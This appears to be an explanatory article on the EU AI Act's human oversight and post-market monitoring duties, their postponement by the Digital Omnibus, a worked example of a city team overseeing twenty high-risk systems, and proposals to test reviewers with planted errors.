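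## The EU AI Act: a duty of competent oversight for every high-risk system

Developers mostly decide for themselves how much of an AI system's work an expert should read. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, limits that freedom for systems it classifies as high-risk. Organizations that use such a system will have to assign competent people to oversee it, but the Act sets no minimum review time or limit on how many systems one person can oversee. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties until December 2027 or later.

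### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

A system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Annex I lists the product laws, including those that cover medical devices. AI in such a product is high-risk if it is a safety component and an outside body must assess the product.

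The provider is whoever places the system on the EU market or puts it into service, usually its developer. The deployer is a person or organization "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional (definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*). If a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants, the company is the provider and an employer that uses the tool is a deployer.

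Article 14 mainly concerns providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, interpret the output correctly, override it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since planted errors misled even physicians trained to evaluate AI output.

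Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar. The overseers can be employees who use the system in their own work, or outsiders. Article 72 requires the provider to keep monitoring the system after sale, following a written plan.

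The duty covers almost every system in these fields. A system that performs only a preparatory task is exempt, though lawyers at the seminar considered what counts as preparatory an open question. The Commission can also limit the duty for AI in products whose own safety laws already give equal protection.

### What applies in December 2026

The amending law is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates are now as follows.

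| Duty | Who has it | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | February 2, 2025, in a weaker form since July 27, 2026 |
| Monitor systems after sale (Article 72) | Providers | August 2, 2026 |
| Design systems for effective oversight (Article 14) | Providers | December 2, 2027 for listed uses, August 2, 2028 for products |
| Assign competent overseers (Article 26) | Deployers | December 2, 2027 for listed uses, August 2, 2028 for products |

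The monitoring duty has formally begun, but it probably has little practical effect so far because it applies to high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including an optional template for providers.

Many systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a type of system is already lawfully on the market when the rules start, the rules will apply to it only after its design changes significantly. But a change outside the design, such as the edit to UW Health's note template, can matter just as much. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

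The legislators gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission had proposed starting the duties only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the duties could begin without the standards. A standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development in December 2025, according to AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency.

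AESIA's own non-binding guide explains why oversight matters with a hypothetical insulin pump whose faulty hardware misreads a patient's blood. The AI proposes the wrong dose, no doctor checks it, and the patient injects it. A doctor checking the dose would need some idea of the patient's normal readings and how the pump can fail, as well as a general understanding of AI.

Even the general training requirement is now weaker. Under the amended Article 4, organizations must support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Article 26 will still require the people who oversee high-risk systems to be competent. The Commission is due to write guidelines on that article, and these could explain how much competence is enough.

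### Twenty systems and a team of three

Article 14 requires overseers to understand the specific system they oversee. An organization with many systems therefore has to acquire that knowledge for each one and update it whenever a system changes.

A hypothetical city government uses 20 high-risk systems for tasks such as ranking job applicants and assessing benefit claims. Three people oversee the systems, with a combined 420 hours a month. Relearning a system after an update takes 20 hours. As in the earlier examples, a deep check takes 30 minutes and detects 80% of faults, a quick check takes two minutes and detects 2%, and 1% of outputs are faulty.

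| How the team works | Reading time per system each month | Chance of at least one catch |
|---|---|---|
| Deep checks, each system changes every four months | 16 hours | about 23% |
| The same, but two people learn each system | 11 hours | about 16% |
| Deep checks, each system changes every month | 1 hour | about 2% |
| Deep checks on the five riskiest systems, which change every four months | 64 hours | about 64% |
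| Quick checks on the other fifteen, without relearning | 5 hours | about 3% |

The last two rows describe a single plan. It catches fewer faults in total than an equal split, but it prevents more harm if a missed fault in the five riskiest systems does at least 1.4 times as much damage as one in the others. Article 14 supports some unevenness, since it requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks". But the team would be responsible for fifteen systems whose current versions it had never learned, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to understand them.

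The city could do better by appointing people who already use the systems. A recruiter who works with the ranking tool every day needs much less time to learn how it tends to behave. The city's three specialists could then collect the users' corrections and look for patterns, which nobody did for the child protection screeners in Allegheny County. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing the work, but when they applied their framework to hiring, they found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

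### What effective oversight requires

In the talk that opened the 2025 seminar, Markus Langer and Sarah Sterz said that an overseer needs enough power over the system, enough knowledge of the situation, and the right intentions. Gaube and colleagues divide the knowledge requirement into having the relevant information available, noticing it, and interpreting it correctly. The Allegheny screeners did not have the relevant information available, because their screen did not display the inputs behind a score.

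An employer's targets can conflict with its staff's intention to oversee an AI system well. An organization that rewards staff for quickly accepting AI outputs gives them a reason not to look for faults, even if they have the skill and authority to correct them.

Manheim and Homewood treat understanding as essential because more review can't replace it. A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first made through inattention, but not one that neither knows how to recognize. This limits the protection from Article 14's special rule for remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for uses such as law enforcement and border control. If neither knows the system is unreliable on blurred images, both may confirm the same wrong match.

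Manheim and Homewood also distinguish oversight from control. Control works before or during use and is meant to prevent failures, as when an insulin pump has a fixed maximum dose. Oversight is meant to detect failures, repair the damage or stop them from happening again. The two overlap when somebody watches a system live and can intervene. The stop button in Article 14 is therefore a means of control, while Article 72 requires oversight. A bank that relies on oversight and reviews a sample of its loan decisions every month may discover a pattern of unfair refusals, but only after it has turned those applicants away.

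Live human oversight is sometimes infeasible. A car's fuel injection system works too fast for anyone to step in. Manheim and Homewood also doubt that people can meaningfully oversee a language model in real time as it edits a complex program's code, because even the program's developers often don't understand what a change will do. Gaube and colleagues say the same may be true of systems in which many agents interact, and suggest containing these with limits set before deployment.

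Manheim and Homewood conclude that a company should have to show that its supervision is sufficient for the risk, and that having a human in the loop does not prove this. One could read Article 14 the same way. If a high-risk system must allow effective oversight, a system that nobody can effectively oversee should not be on the market. But the Act does not define "effectively", and the seminar's legal experts were still debating when oversight is effective enough.

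### How mandatory oversight can mislead

Critics worry that a legal duty will produce overseers who can't do the job. Ben Green made this kind of criticism in a 2022 paper, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Gaube and colleagues cite it when they say that having overseers does not guarantee less risk and may create an illusion of control. They add that an organization may blame an individual overseer for a failure that its designers or managers caused. Madeleine Clare Elish, who later studied the Sepsis Watch nurses, has described this danger.

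*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls such arrangements "fictional human oversight". A reviewer officially approves each decision but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive to judge it independently. Suppose a benefits office has one employee approve 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. Its records would show that a person reviewed every case, even though the employee had an average of only 72 seconds for each.

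Useless review wastes money, but it does more damage if it replaces other precautions. AESIA's guide advises that the less people can oversee a system, the more demanding the other checks should be. An office that overestimates its reviewer may therefore test the software less thoroughly than it would with no reviewer.

Manheim and Homewood mention a simple measure that would expose the problem, the product of the coverage, detection and remediation rates. If the benefits office reviews every decision, recognizes 10% of the faults and corrects half of those, it fixes 5% of all faults. An office that reviews only a quarter of its decisions, but recognizes 80% of the faults in them and corrects 90% of those, fixes 18%. A rule that requires only a human signature on every decision would favor the first office, even though it fixes fewer faults.

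Kasneci and Kasneci offer an argument, not a survey, so it is unclear how much oversight is fictional in their sense. The earlier cases suggest that the extent varies a lot. Staff in Allegheny County often made good decisions despite wrong scores, while Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands the company planted.

### Testing the overseers

Like Mitchell and colleagues, Kasneci and Kasneci propose planting errors to test whether reviewers can do the job. Such a test can be fairly small. If a reviewer must find at least 13 of 20 planted errors to pass, someone who recognizes 80% of such errors would pass about 97% of the time, and someone who recognizes 40% would pass about 2% of the time. Running the test once a year for each of the city's 20 systems would mean reading 400 planted cases. At half an hour each, that would take 200 hours, or about 4% of the team's time. Somebody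 would also have to invent realistic errors and remove them before they affected anyone.

Planting errors can also help show why an approval rate is high. If reviewers approve nearly everything, either the system is very good or they are not really checking, and Kasneci and Kasneci warn against confusing the two. Frequent overrides are ambiguous too. Allegheny's screeners disputed many scores, apparently without discovering the technical fault behind some of them.

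These tests would show whether a reviewer can spot the kinds of error somebody has already thought of, but not whether the reviewer would have noticed an unforeseen one, such as ChatGPT's goblins. Good results could therefore also create some false assurance, especially if the organization reuses the same errors every year.

Detecting a fault is also not enough unless someone acts on it. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend deciding in advance which failures would stop or reverse a release, and checking afterwards whether reviewers could change the outcome. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers might have done well on a detection test, but the company overruled them.

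### Budget and authority

The main argument for a legal duty is that organizations often don't pay for oversight without one, as the radiologists' complaints about time and staff suggest. Gaube and colleagues stress that for oversight to be effective, an organization has to assign people to it and train them. Article 26 will give a department head a legal reason to ask for funding for this, and will strengthen the position of an overseer who wants to stop a system that managers like. EU countries must set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, which could apply to organizations that ignore the duty.

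This duty is a good answer to critics who would leave oversight voluntary, but it is better at ensuring that overseers have authority than that they have knowledge. A company can give an overseer the right to stop a system in a day, but the overseer needs much longer to learn how the system behaves. If authorities ask only for a name and a training certificate, the easiest way to comply will be to appoint someone with a certificate and give them too little time. Requiring evidence from planted errors and past interventions would make that harder.

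If organizations have to pay for competent oversight, they may also decide to use fewer high-risk systems. With 15 systems instead of 20, the city's team could spend 23 hours a month instead of 16 reading each system's outputs, and the team's chance of catching a fault in a given system would rise from 23% to 31%.
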